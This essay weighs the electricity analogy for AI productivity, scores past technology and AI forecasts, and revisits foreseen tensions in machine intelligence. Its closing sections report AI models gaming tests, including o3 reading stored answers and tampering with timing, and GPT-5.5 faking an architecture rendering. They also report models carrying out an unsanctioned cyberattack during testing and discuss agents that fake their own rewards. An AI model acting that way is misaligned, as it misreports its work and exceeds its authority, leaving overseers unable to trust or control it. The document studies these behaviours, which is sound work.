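David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, add two causes that had less to do with the factories. Electricity became much cheaper after 1914–17, as large regional power companies replaced small local ones. Labour became much more expensive, because mass immigration from Europe ended. Hourly industrial wages after 1920 were 50–70% higher, relative to other prices, than ten years earlier, which gave owners a strong reason to save labour. So the productivity surge of the 1920s came from both electricity and a change in the labour market, and nobody could have predicted the labour market change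 by studying motors.

Britain built most of its national grid only between 1929 and 1933, yet by the end of the 1930s its factories were about as electrified as America's. David and Wright explain that a country that starts later can copy what works and avoid the pioneers' mistakes. Electrification therefore did not have to take forty years.

David's article looked prescient when American productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s. Applied to AI, his account suggests that gains will stay small while firms add AI to their existing routines and will grow once they redesign the work around it. But David and Wright thought the analogy could show only that it was too early to be disappointed in computers. They warned against using it to conclude that a surge in productivity was inevitable, or to predict how fast computers would spread or what path they would follow.

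### General-purpose technologies and the J-curve

In 1995 the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg defined a general-purpose technology as one that many industries use, that keeps improving for a long time, and that helps those industries make inventions of their own. Unit drive fits the last part of the definition well, since the motor made a better factory possible but somebody still had to design the factory.

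AI appears to have all three features, but we can't tell from this how long the further inventions will take. The category of general-purpose technologies is also loosely defined. David and Wright noticed that other economists' lists ran from the waterwheel to the laser, and worried that history might not have been long enough for so many revolutions. Even the two standard examples, electricity and information technology, differ. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, found that electricity spread more widely and that productivity slowed more sharply in the computer era.

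Reorganising also distorts productivity statistics. Suppose a firm's 100 workers make 1,000 chairs a week. The firm moves ten of them to designing a better layout, so output falls to 900 and measured productivity falls by 10%. Their design is valuable, but the statistics mostly omit it. Later all 100 workers return to making chairs and produce 1,200 a week. Productivity now appears to have risen by a third, though it is only a fifth higher than at the start.

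Measured productivity dips and then climbs, roughly in the shape of a J. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson modeled this effect for the United States in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). When they counted the hidden investments that went with computer hardware and software, productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official figure. In the paper's 2018 version, they judged that the same effect from AI was still small but growing.

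The J-curve is a poor forecast by itself, because a firm that spends a year on a useless reorganisation shows the same dip in productivity. Disappointing statistics could precede later gains or simply reflect wasted effort. One could tell which by checking whether the firms that reorganised earliest have started to outperform the others.

### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the strongest current use of the electricity analogy. Their "normal" technologies include major ones such as electricity, and they expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades. They distinguish four stages: inventing AI methods, developing products, deciding to use them, and the slow changes in firms and laws that follow. Each stage has its own speed limit, so a sudden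 advance in methods need not cause a sudden change in the economy.

They give several reasons for this, and safety is the best documented. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about 50 uses of software to make decisions about people, such as predicting which defendants will reoffend. Most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. Newer methods can fail in ways that are hard to spot in advance. The company Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly predicting what doctors already knew.

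Developers also have to learn from the real world. AlphaZero mastered chess in hours by playing against itself, but driverless cars took more than two decades, because developers could not let them learn by crashing millions of times on public roads. Much of a company's knowledge is not written down, so an AI may have to learn it separately in each company.

Finally, people take time to change their habits. An August 2024 survey found that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but most used it rarely, and it assisted with only 0.5–3.5% of all working hours. If it saved a quarter of the time in those hours, output per hour would rise by 0.125–0.875%. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, sum up the difference as "deployment is not diffusion". Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered reasoning models, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on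 any given day.

These mechanisms are not all the same as the ones that delayed electricity, so the length of the old delay can't simply carry over:

| Cause of delay in electrification | Does AI share it? |
|---|---|
| Old factories still worked | Less, because a firm can rent AI over the internet and keep its buildings, though old software and routines remain |
| Power was expensive at first | Less, because many firms can afford to start and the price of a given quality of AI keeps falling |
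| Few people knew how to redesign a factory | Yes, but AI may be able to help with the redesign |
| Managers had to reorganise work and retrain staff | Yes |

### Can AI do the work of adoption?

Unlike a dynamo, an AI system can help a firm adopt it, by writing the software that connects it to the firm's records, explaining to new users how it works and suggesting how to rearrange the work. Factory owners in 1900 had to wait for a generation of engineers to learn unit drive, but once one AI system can do such a job, a developer can run thousands of copies. *Lab vs. Life*, a critical reading of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, reports a related suggestion that in becoming superhuman at programming, an AI might develop general skills that let it master other work without much feedback.

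Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the obstacles are mostly outside the AI, so a better AI can't remove them. They add that AI often speeds up steps that earlier technology had already made fast, while the slow steps involve regulation or other outside constraints. These slow steps are the weak links that Jones expects to hold back growth. American air traffic control, for instance, still uses mid-twentieth-century technology even though there is no shortage of good designs to replace it.

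Both sides can be right about different parts of the delay. Suppose a hospital needs two years to connect its records to an AI system, one to train its staff, and two to satisfy regulators and insurers. If AI connects the records ten times as fast and halves the training time, the total falls from five years to 2.7. Further improvements in AI could save at most another 0.7 years unless the regulators and insurers also moved faster.

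New firms may matter more than faster reorganisation of old ones. A company founded around AI, like a newcomer building an electric factory, has no old routines to replace, and it can take customers from established companies that do. This works better in advertising than in hospitals, where a newcomer needs the same licences as everyone else.

*AI is not normal technology*, a post on LessWrong, makes the more basic objection that AI's effects could arrive gradually at first without AI belonging in the same class as earlier technologies. This is correct. A slow start is weak evidence that AI belongs in that class, because a technology that later spread ten times as fast as electricity could look like electricity for the first few years.

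### Adoption and output in 2026

IBTimes UK's *Economists Warn of Permanent AI Layoffs* reports that in a November discussion, the economist Jared Bernstein put the AI industry's revenue at just under $300 billion, four years after the launch of ChatGPT. Four years after Edison opened his New York station, according to Devine, American businesses were running about 250 electric motors of the leading make. Spending on AI has grown much faster, but businesses can buy a technology without reorganising around it. The Irish Times' *Why do politicians want AI to go faster?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, whose company profits from fast adoption, called adoption "surprisingly slow" given what is possible.

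Headline figures on AI's contribution to output are easy to misread because they mostly measure the building of AI, not its use. In October, Fortune (2025) reported Harvard economist Jason Furman's calculation that investment in information-processing equipment and software had accounted for 92% of American economic growth in the first half of 2025. Furman cautioned that growth would probably not have been near zero without the boom, since interest rates and electricity prices would have been lower.

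The calculation also left out imports. Gross domestic product (GDP) counts only what a country produces, so a $100 million data centre with $75 million of foreign equipment adds about $25 million to GDP. The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington* reports that, after accounting for imports, Goldman Sachs economists found that AI investment made "basically zero" difference to growth in 2025.

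Furman's November 2026 estimates fall between those extremes. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* he put the effect of data-centre construction at about 0.3% of GDP, or about 0.6% when combined with the extra spending by shareholders caused by the stock market boom. A rough calculation gives a similar figure for construction. According to CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular*, the largest technology companies will double their spending in 2026 to around $800 billion, an increase of about $400 billion. If they spent the whole increase in the United States and three quarters of it went on imports, the share Furman estimates for data centres, GDP would rise by $100 billion, or 0.3% of $31 trillion.

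None of this shows that AI makes anyone more productive. Spending on a half-built power station would also have raised GDP. Output per hour would be better evidence. In the United States it has grown by 2.5–3% a year since late 2023, up from 1–2% in the late 2010s, according to *Something feels weird about this economy* (Smith, 2026). In February, a Stanford AI expert took the 2025 figures as a sign that the rising part of the J-curve had begun (Ma, 2026, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*).

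The use of AI probably did not start this faster growth. By August 2024, productivity had already been growing faster for most of a year, but generative AI would have raised output per hour by less than 1% in total, even at the top of the survey's range. Smith also reports that the economist Ernie Tedeschi found the biggest improvement in manufacturing and links it to the construction of data centres. In the 1920s, by contrast, productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 groups of manufacturing industries. Furman calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large".

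AI can now prove famous conjectures, but its use has so far barely shown up in national output, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. People who expect a sudden change later would also expect small gains at this point, so the evidence hardly separates the two views. It does count against the prediction that better models would bring large economic gains within a year or two.

The claim that AI speeds up its own adoption is easier to test. Researchers could measure how long firms take to go from first paying for AI to producing more per hour. If the claim is right, firms that started in 2026 should take much less time than similar firms that started in 2023. Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast that adoption will take decades would be wrong if productivity grew by 5% a year across most industries in the early 2030s, as it did in American manufacturing in the 1920s. They accept that they might be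 wrong, especially if AI learns to improve itself.

### When an analogy supports a forecast

An analogy can support a forecast if researchers have identified the mechanism in the old case, found it in the new one and measured how fast it works there. Trials of long-term survival meet this standard, because researchers must wait to see how long patients live even if AI designs the drug. The electricity case meets only part of it. Firms still have to reorganise before they get the full benefit of AI, so it is reasonable to expect the gains to lag behind the purchases. But nobody has measured how long reorganising takes with AI's help, so the analogy can't support a forecast of when the gains will arrive.

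The history of electricity does not show when a productivity surge from AI would begin, because nothing in it shows which event in AI corresponds to the opening of Edison's New York power station. Electricity's productivity surge began 37 years after that station opened. Counting 37 years from the launch of ChatGPT in 2022 gives 2059. Counting from 2012, when a neural network won a major image-recognition contest and set off the deep learning boom, gives 2049, and counting from Rosenblatt's perceptron of 1958 gives 1995.

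The comparison with human evolution is even less conclusive, because scientists still disagree about how much of our success came from larger brains and how much from language, which let each generation build on what the last one had learned. If brains mattered most, a modest gain in an AI's ability might have enormous effects. If shared knowledge mattered most, it would be more useful to study how well AI systems share what they learn with each other.

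## How accurate have forecasts of technology and AI been?

No analogy gives a reliable date for AI's effects, so governments and companies also ask experts, statisticians and enthusiastic amateurs for forecasts. People have forecast technology systematically since the 1940s, and researchers have scored more than a thousand of these forecasts for accuracy. The scores range from 3% to 100%, depending on who made the forecasts and who scored them.

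### How forecasters work, and how to mark them

The simplest method is to survey experts and report the median answer. After the Second World War RAND, an American research organisation, developed a more elaborate version called the Delphi method, which the National Academies treat as the start of formal technology forecasting. Each expert answers alone, sees a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their answer. The experts stay anonymous, so nobody has to defer to the most famous expert.

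Other forecasters extrapolate a trend, as people do with METR's time horizons, or build a model. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model, for example, estimated how much compute it would take to match the human brain and when developers could afford it. A scenario describes one possible future in detail, often to help planners prepare for it. In a forecasting tournament, many people give probabilities on precisely worded questions, and the organisers score them once the outcomes are known.

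A common measure is the Brier score:

> penalty = (p − x)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who says 90% gets a penalty of 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50% gets 0.25 every time, so a forecaster who averages more than 0.25 would have done better by always saying 50%.

### One hundred inventions by the year 2000

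In 1967 the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright, 2002) reports that a panel of eight rated each forecast on a five-point scale, and about 45% came out as accurate. The panel gave its best ratings to cheap worldwide communication, business computers and satellite television, and its worst to human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, compared with at most 50% in any other field.

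Kahn and Wiener said they would probably agree with 90–95% of these estimates. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, takes this to mean they expected at least 90 of the 100 to come true. If they gave each one a 90% chance, their average penalty was 0.45 × 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.81 = 0.45, far worse than saying 50% every time. The wording is ambiguous, but they gave a separate list of "less likely" innovations odds of up to five to one in favor (83%). Even at 83% for each item on the main list, the penalty would have been 0.39.

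The forecasters were badly overconfident, but it is harder to say whether 45% is a poor score. Nobody asked other experts in 1967 about the same 100 innovations, so there is nothing to compare it with.

### Larger samples

Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, collected 761 checkable forecasts from 16 reports by bodies such as NASA, the United Nations and RAND. Each looked at least ten years ahead, and Mullins's team found enough evidence to mark 435 of them. A forecast usually passed if the event happened within 30% of the predicted time. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for the year 2000 passed if the event came between 1997 and 2003. Overall 35% passed, and these were the results for the five most common methods:

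| Method | Forecasts marked | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Extrapolating measured trends | 80 | 48% |
| Judging trends without measurements | 37 | 41% |
| Models | 109 | 38% |
| Scenarios and games | 133 | 30% |
| Asking experts | 61 | 16% |

Forecasts based on measured trends seem to beat expert forecasts by three to one, but the gap may be due as much to the subjects as to the methods. Half of the measured-trend forecasts come from a single UN report on urban and rural populations, which change slowly. Nearly all the expert forecasts come from one 1964 RAND study, which covered subjects such as weapons and medicine.

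Some expert forecasts were also hard to interpret. The RAND study predicted that soldiers would have a light, rocket-type weapon by 1984, but the bazooka had been in service since 1942. The people grading this forecast assumed they must have misunderstood it.

Forecasts more than 20 years ahead were counted as correct about as often as ten-year forecasts (36% against 34%). The scoring rule probably helped the longer forecasts, because it allows a 30-year forecast to be off by nine years in either direction, but a ten-year forecast by only three.

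*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), an earlier study of 300 forecasts, assessed separately whether predicted events happened and when, which a pass mark combines. It found that experts had the largest number of forecasts that eventually came true, while quantitative methods were the most accurate on timing. This is compatible with the experts' poor results in Mullins's table, because a forecast can eventually come true even if the event happens 15 years late. The study also found that forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late, so adding a few years to every date would not have improved them.

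### Why two fair markers disagree

In 2022 two writers reached opposite conclusions about how accurate futurists had been. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history. A common objection was that nobody can see that far ahead, so he commissioned Arb Research to score the non-fiction predictions of three science fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Karnofsky (2022), in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, called Asimov's record impressive, Clarke's solid and Heinlein's bad. The software engineer Dan Luu assessed people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, and the best of those he could score got 10% of their predictions right.

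They had chosen different people, which explains some of the gap. They also treated near misses differently. Karnofsky left out every prediction that Arb had marked "ambiguous or near miss", whereas Luu leaves out ambiguous predictions but counts a near miss as a miss. Arb put both in one category, so Luu's rule would give each writer a score somewhere between the last two columns:

| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous or near miss | Score leaving out the unclear group | Score if they were all misses |
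|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

This lowers the scores by at most ten points, too little to explain the disagreement. The graders may differ more over what counts as a prediction. One passage that Arb marked as clearly right is only a question about whether computers would make professional sport dull. Luu would not have graded it, since no outcome could have made it wrong. Strict readers can also disagree with each other. Heinlein wrote in 1949 that space travel would come in much less than 50 years. Arb marked this incorrect, although Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth in 1961, and a reader of Karnofsky's essay complained.

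Assessments of the same forecaster can differ widely, as they do for Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who expects technology to keep accelerating. An admirer scored a list of his predictions as 86% correct, while Luu scored the same list as 7% correct. In a third assessment, volunteers rated 105 of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019. Karnofsky concluded that 12% of the predictions were true, but Luu points out that 12% was the share of all individual ratings that were "true". When Luu averaged the ratings for each prediction, only three of the 105 rounded to "true".

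For example, suppose eight people rate 100 predictions, and each prediction gets one "true" and seven "false" ratings. Then 12.5% of the ratings are "true", but no prediction has a majority of "true" ratings.

Luu is right about the arithmetic, and his strictness suits anyone who has to act on a forecast as written. But Karnofsky was asking whether people can foresee anything useful decades ahead, so near misses should count for something. A hit rate also means little without some measure of how hard the predictions were. The economist Bryan Caplan has won 23 out of 23 bets, mostly by betting against people who expected something dramatic. Arb rated difficulty, and I find the results on the hardest predictions more informative than the overall scores. Asimov got 10 of these right and 11 wrong, while Heinlein got one right and 16 wrong.

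### Early forecasts of AI

I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that his intelligence explosion would come in 1978. By 1970 he had moved the date for an ultraintelligent machine to about 1994, give or take ten years. This fits a pattern that Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala reported in 2012, in which forecasters tend to say human-level AI is 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they make the forecast.

The pattern rests on limited data. In a separate review of past AI forecasts, Muehlhauser (2016) found that about 70% of one collection came from three groups: the first AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people whom one interviewer questioned in 2011–12.

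Muehlhauser also found that later writers had exaggerated the early hype. The most extravagant forecast came from a 1970 article in *Life* magazine, which quoted Marvin Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article also got Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald". Herbert Simon, another founder of the field, did write in 1960 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within 20 years. But he said on the same occasion that people would keep an economic advantage in jobs that required dealing flexibly with rough surroundings or meeting people face to face.

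A 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists is better evidence of what the field believed than the famous quotations. About 27% expected AI to reach adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% in more than 50 years. Most were less optimistic than the quotations suggest, but more than half still expected it by 2022, which was too early.

Experts did much better on narrower questions. A 2016 survey asked AI researchers when machines would reach milestones such as writing a high-school history essay. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* later compared 12 of their dates with what happened and found six too early and six too late. Only one outcome fell outside the experts' 90% range, because they had been confident that AI would by then beat people at the video game Angry Birds. A well-calibrated group should expect about one such miss in 12.

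### What surveys and platforms expect now

Forecast dates for general-purpose AI have moved much earlier. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review, compares surveys, forecasting platforms and models. In 2022, AI researchers gave a median date of 2060 for machines that could outperform people at every task, and a year later they gave 2047. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, the median for a less demanding definition moved from about 2070 in 2020 to 2033 in early 2026. The forecast went from 50 years ahead to seven, so Armstrong and Sotala's pattern no longer holds on Metaculus.

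The 2023 survey also asked when machines could fully automate human labour. The median answer was 2116, 69 years later than the median answer for when machines could outperform people at every task. Jobs consist of tasks, so a machine that outperforms people at every task should be able to do every job. The gap suggests that many respondents did not have a settled view.

Sarma and colleagues find weaknesses in every forecasting method. Experts have no track record of forecasting a machine that doesn't yet exist. Forecasting platforms do well on precise short-term questions, but people have little reason to tie up money in them for decades, and a precise definition of general intelligence is usually too narrow. Compute models make their assumptions explicit, so critics can examine them, but the assumptions may still be wrong. In one model that Luu examined, the chance of transformative AI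 by 2100 ranged from 34% to 88% depending on how much cheaper computing became, and he thought the modellers had guessed how much cheaper it would become.

Language models drafted most of the RAND review, and its human researchers report having to correct invented citations and confused concepts. At least one confusion remains in the review, which sometimes defines the survey's milestone as outperforming people at every task and sometimes as doing most jobs as well as a typical person. The second definition comes from an older survey and is much easier to meet.

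### Recent forecasts that came due

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI specialists and superforecasters, people with excellent records on earlier questions, spent months trying to persuade each other about risks to humanity. At the end they still disagreed widely about AI. The institute later checked some of the short-term forecasts. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and the specialists 8.6%, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. An AI did so in July 2025, only three years after both groups had been confident that it wouldn't. One question isn't enough to show which group forecasts better.

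The institute's newer panel of experts disagreed about whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of them put the probability at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less. Alpöge's computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, came about a year after the institute published these answers. He found it with Claude, so the question is settled only if a proof by a person and an AI together counts. If it does, a forecast of 81% gets a penalty of 0.04 and a forecast of 30% gets 0.49.

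Some optimists had expected this too soon. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of graded forecasts, records that Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. The collection marks this forecast false. The Riemann proof came less than 11 months after McLau's deadline, with the help of another company's AI. Victor Taelin, a programmer, had offered to bet up to $100,000 that his own project would reach general intelligence by the end of 2025, and he was also wrong.

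The best-known optimistic forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Its authors graded their own predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace, according to Intelligibberish's *The Prediction Reckoning* (2026). At that rate, an event predicted for 20 months after publication would take about 31 months. For example, they expected AI to score 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, but the best score was 74.5%. They also expected the leading AI company to be worth $500 billion by June, and it reached that value in October.

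Cotra's January forecast of AI time horizons at the end of 2026 was too low. Her median was 24 hours, and she gave a 60% chance of a figure between about 15 and 40 hours. By March she expected more than 100 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 12 hours in early February, and if horizons kept doubling every 131 days, they would reach nearly 70 hours by the end of December.

The measurement was still compatible with her original forecast. The lower end of the interval for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 hours, and the same calculation from there gives about 30 hours, well within her original range. She changed her mind partly because the model had also solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 software tasks that METR estimated at over eight hours. Other agents had written a compiler and a web browser, which would take one person weeks or months. She also doubted that METR could build tasks long enough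 to measure the horizon at the end of the year, in which case nobody could properly score either forecast.

*AI 2027* overestimated how fast AI would progress in 2025, while Cotra underestimated the pace for 2026. Slowing every forecast to correct the first error would have made the second worse.

AI sceptics' forecasts have been checked less often. In *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* (2026), Luu examined the forecasts of Zitron, whom Luu considers the most widely cited sceptic. In a November 2024 talk, Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said that big technology companies were pushing AI because they no longer knew how to grow. Meta's revenue rose 22% in 2025 and 30% in the first half of 2026. Over the same periods, revenue rose 15% and 23% at Google's parent company, and 17% and 18% at Microsoft.

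Zitron gave no date for Meta's death, so a defender could say that the company is dying but hasn't died yet. Luu replies that Zitron's reasoning was also wrong, because it relied on another company's estimate of Facebook's traffic, while Meta's own figures showed no lasting decline. This is evidence against Zitron's judgment of businesses, but it is little evidence about what AI can do.

Gary Marcus made a sceptical forecast about AI's abilities. He predicted that by the end of 2025 no single system would manage more than four of the tasks on a list he had drawn up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. *2025 in AI predictions* marks this correct and finds that AI could perhaps do one of the tasks. The forecast was easy to check because he had named the tasks, the number and the date.

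### Dates, capabilities and limits

Forecasters seem better at predicting what technology will do than when it will do it, as Fye and colleagues found. This is partly because a forecast without a date must come true at least as often as the same forecast with one. For example, "People will land on Mars by 2040" can't be true unless people land on Mars. Undated forecasts are also almost impossible to refute. Nobody has compared dated and undated forecasts of equal difficulty, so we don't know how much harder it is to predict dates.

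Accuracy also varies by field. Albright found forecasts about computers more accurate than others, as did Fye and colleagues and *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018). The steady progress described by Moore's law is a likely reason, as Albright suggests. If so, forecasts about AI benefit less, because AI progress has been slower than forecasters expected one year and faster the next.

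There is hardly any evidence on how accurately people have forecast the limits of technologies. The closest is *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976), which checked predictions by Americans and found that fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. Technical expertise made little difference. Predictions that things would stay the same were not significantly more or less accurate than predictions of change. But a prediction of no change isn't necessarily a prediction about limits, because the forecaster may think a change is possible but that nobody will bother to make it.

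No one appears to have scored a large, unselected set of predictions that a technology would be unable to do something. Such a study would need predictions with dates, because a claim that something will never happen can be proved wrong but not right. Forecasting tournaments have collected many of these. For example, a forecast of a 2.3% chance that AI will win a gold medal by 2025 is also a forecast of a 97.7% chance that it won't. Researchers could take every AI question on which forecasters gave less than 10% and count how often the event happened. If it happened much more than 10% of the time, forecasters have been too quick to predict limits.

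Wise did find one clear difference. People were significantly worse at predicting the effects of a technology than at predicting the technology itself.

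## Which tensions were foreseen, and which limits appeared only in use?

Wise found that predictions of a technology's effects had a poor record, but a few writers correctly described problems with machines that did not exist yet. Most of these problems were tensions between two good qualities.

### Infallibility and intelligence

In 1946 Alan Turing and his group wrote a library of programs for the ACE, a computer that nobody had yet built, according to the University of Auckland's *Alan Turing*. In a lecture on the ACE in February 1947, he said that an infallible machine cannot also be intelligent.

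Logicians had proved that, for certain systems of logic, no machine can tell in every case whether a formula is provable, so a machine that never makes a mistake must sometimes give no answer. The objection to machine intelligence was that a human mathematician who got stuck would look for new methods of proof and eventually settle the matter. Turing replied that mathematicians also make mistakes when they try new methods, but people give them another chance and would not do the same for a machine. If a machine is allowed to make mistakes too, the theorems set no limit on its intelligence.

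AI mathematics now works much as this argument suggests. OpenAI's model failed on most of the open problems the company gave it in 2026. Anyone who accepts only proofs that pass a strict checker will see hardly any errors but get no answer to most questions. Pairing a fallible guesser with a checker therefore reduces the tension but doesn't remove it.

Hallucination fits less closely, because a language model that makes up a fact is not trying out a new method of reasoning, and it could output "I don't know" instead without being any less intelligent.

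### Intelligence and obedience

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, disputed the common belief that machines will always stay under human control because they can only produce what people put into them. He pointed to draughts programs that could beat their programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play.

Wiener compared an intelligent machine to a slave. A slaveholder wants someone who is clever enough to help and always obeys, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He thought that clever Greek slaves must often have controlled their Roman masters. He did not explain why, but a likely reason is that a helper is most useful for settling matters the owner has not thought through, which are also the matters the owner does not control.

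Wiener also worried about speed. People can stop a machine in time only if they understand what it is doing, and they may not understand until the damage is done. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. *Exploratory Engineering in Artificial Intelligence* gives a real case, in which automatic trading programs lost the firm Knight Capital $440 million on 1 August 2012.

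In July 2026, during testing by OpenAI, AI models planned and carried out a cyberattack on another AI company, Hugging Face, without human direction (Fortune, 2026). This fits Wiener's general fear, but it is weak evidence for the tension he saw between intelligence and obedience, since a simple program with a serious fault can also do things nobody wanted. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra, released in September, as both its most intelligent model and the one that best follows human intentions. The company based one of its new tests on the Hugging Face incident. If OpenAI is right, intelligence and obedience increased together. This is consistent with Wiener's claim, which was only that nobody can have both completely. Researchers could test a stronger version of his claim by giving models of different ability the same training in obedience and comparing how often each oversteps its instructions.

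### Automation and skill

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge examined what happens to the people who run factories and aircraft when computers take over most of the work. She describes a designer who thinks the operator is unreliable and so automates as much as possible. The operator must then do whatever the designer could not work out how to automate, watch the automatic system, and take over when it fails.

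Automation makes it harder for operators to take over because their skills fade without use. They usually have to step in when something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual despite having had little practice. Suppose a plant needs someone to step in once a week, and better automation cuts this to once every five years, only in emergencies. An operator's chances to practise would fall from about 50 a year to eight in a 40-year career.

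Watching is no easier, because even a highly motivated person cannot pay close attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens. Managers can make operators write down the readings, but people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. If a company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than people do, the person checking it has no good way to tell which decisions are wrong.

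Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for part of each shift, training them on simulators, and designing automatic systems to fail obviously. She added that if people must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods and a speed they can follow, even when others would be more efficient. Human checking therefore reduces the benefit of automation. Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012) found in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* that technology had become faster and more reliable since Bainbridge wrote, but the ironies remained.

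The best recent evidence about fading skills comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues studied doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to spot growths in the bowel. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so different patients or a heavier workload might explain part of the drop.

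Bainbridge's point about leftover tasks fits the grading of the Remote Labor Index, a test built from 240 paid freelance projects. Human graders are expensive, so the researchers tried AI graders, which scored GPT-5.5 almost three times as high as they should have. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* describes an architecture project in which GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a building while its 3D model was still flawed. To catch this, a grader had to open the model in professional software and inspect the geometry. AI agents are worst at this kind of work, so people had to keep doing it.

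A September story about human raters is a weaker match, because Bainbridge was writing about people who try to pay attention and can't, and these workers had stopped trying. Contractors paid to rate ChatGPT's answers have lost work for using AI to do it, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*. Another contractor, who had worked for several firms, admitted to choosing at random or deliberately picking the worst answer.

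### Rewards and the delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau derived a tension from the mathematics of idealised AI agents. They imagined a "delusion box" that sits between an agent and the world and lets the agent rewrite its own observations. An agent that learns from rewards receives the reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, as part of what it observes, so it can set the box to show a reward of 1 forever.

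Let P be the agent's estimate of the probability that it has such a box, and r the average reward it expects from honest work. Using the box is worth at least P, because the agent gets a reward of 1 if the box is real. Honest work is worth at most P·r + (1 − P), because the agent expects r if the box is real and can get no more than 1 if it isn't. Using the box is therefore certain to look better once:

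> P > 1 / (2 − r)

If honest work earns 0.5 on average, the agent will use the box by the time it is 67% sure that the box exists. If honest work earns 0.9, it may wait until it is 91% sure.

Ring and Orseau argued that other agents would also use the delusion box to fake their observations. An agent that has to reach a goal would fake observations of success whenever that was quicker than succeeding. An agent rewarded for correct predictions would feed itself something easy to predict. Only an agent that seeks knowledge would avoid relying on the box, because it learns nothing new about the world from fake observations. Their reasoning assumes agents with unlimited computing power that have already explored their surroundings, and they called their results "statements" and "arguments" rather than theorems. LessWrong's *Delusion Box* notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk,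 had already argued that an ideal reward-seeking agent would find ways to control its own rewards.

In June 2025 METR published examples of real models doing something similar in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*. Asked to make a program run faster, OpenAI's o3 instead wrote code that found the correct answer where the scoring program had stored it, returned that answer, and interfered with the timing. o3 took shortcuts of this sort in about 30% of runs on one set of research tasks, but in fewer than 1% on a larger set of software tasks. METR asked o3 ten times whether this was what the user had wanted, and it answered no each time.

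The outcome closely matches the prediction, but the mechanism matches only loosely. Ring and Orseau's agent uses the box because it calculates that doing so will bring more reward. OpenAI had already trained o3 when METR tested it, so cheating on the tests earned it no reward. A simpler explanation is that similar shortcuts had earned rewards during training. This is closer to a more ordinary failure that Ring and Orseau mention, in which a robot rewarded for moving forward and avoiding obstacles soon learns to drive in circles.

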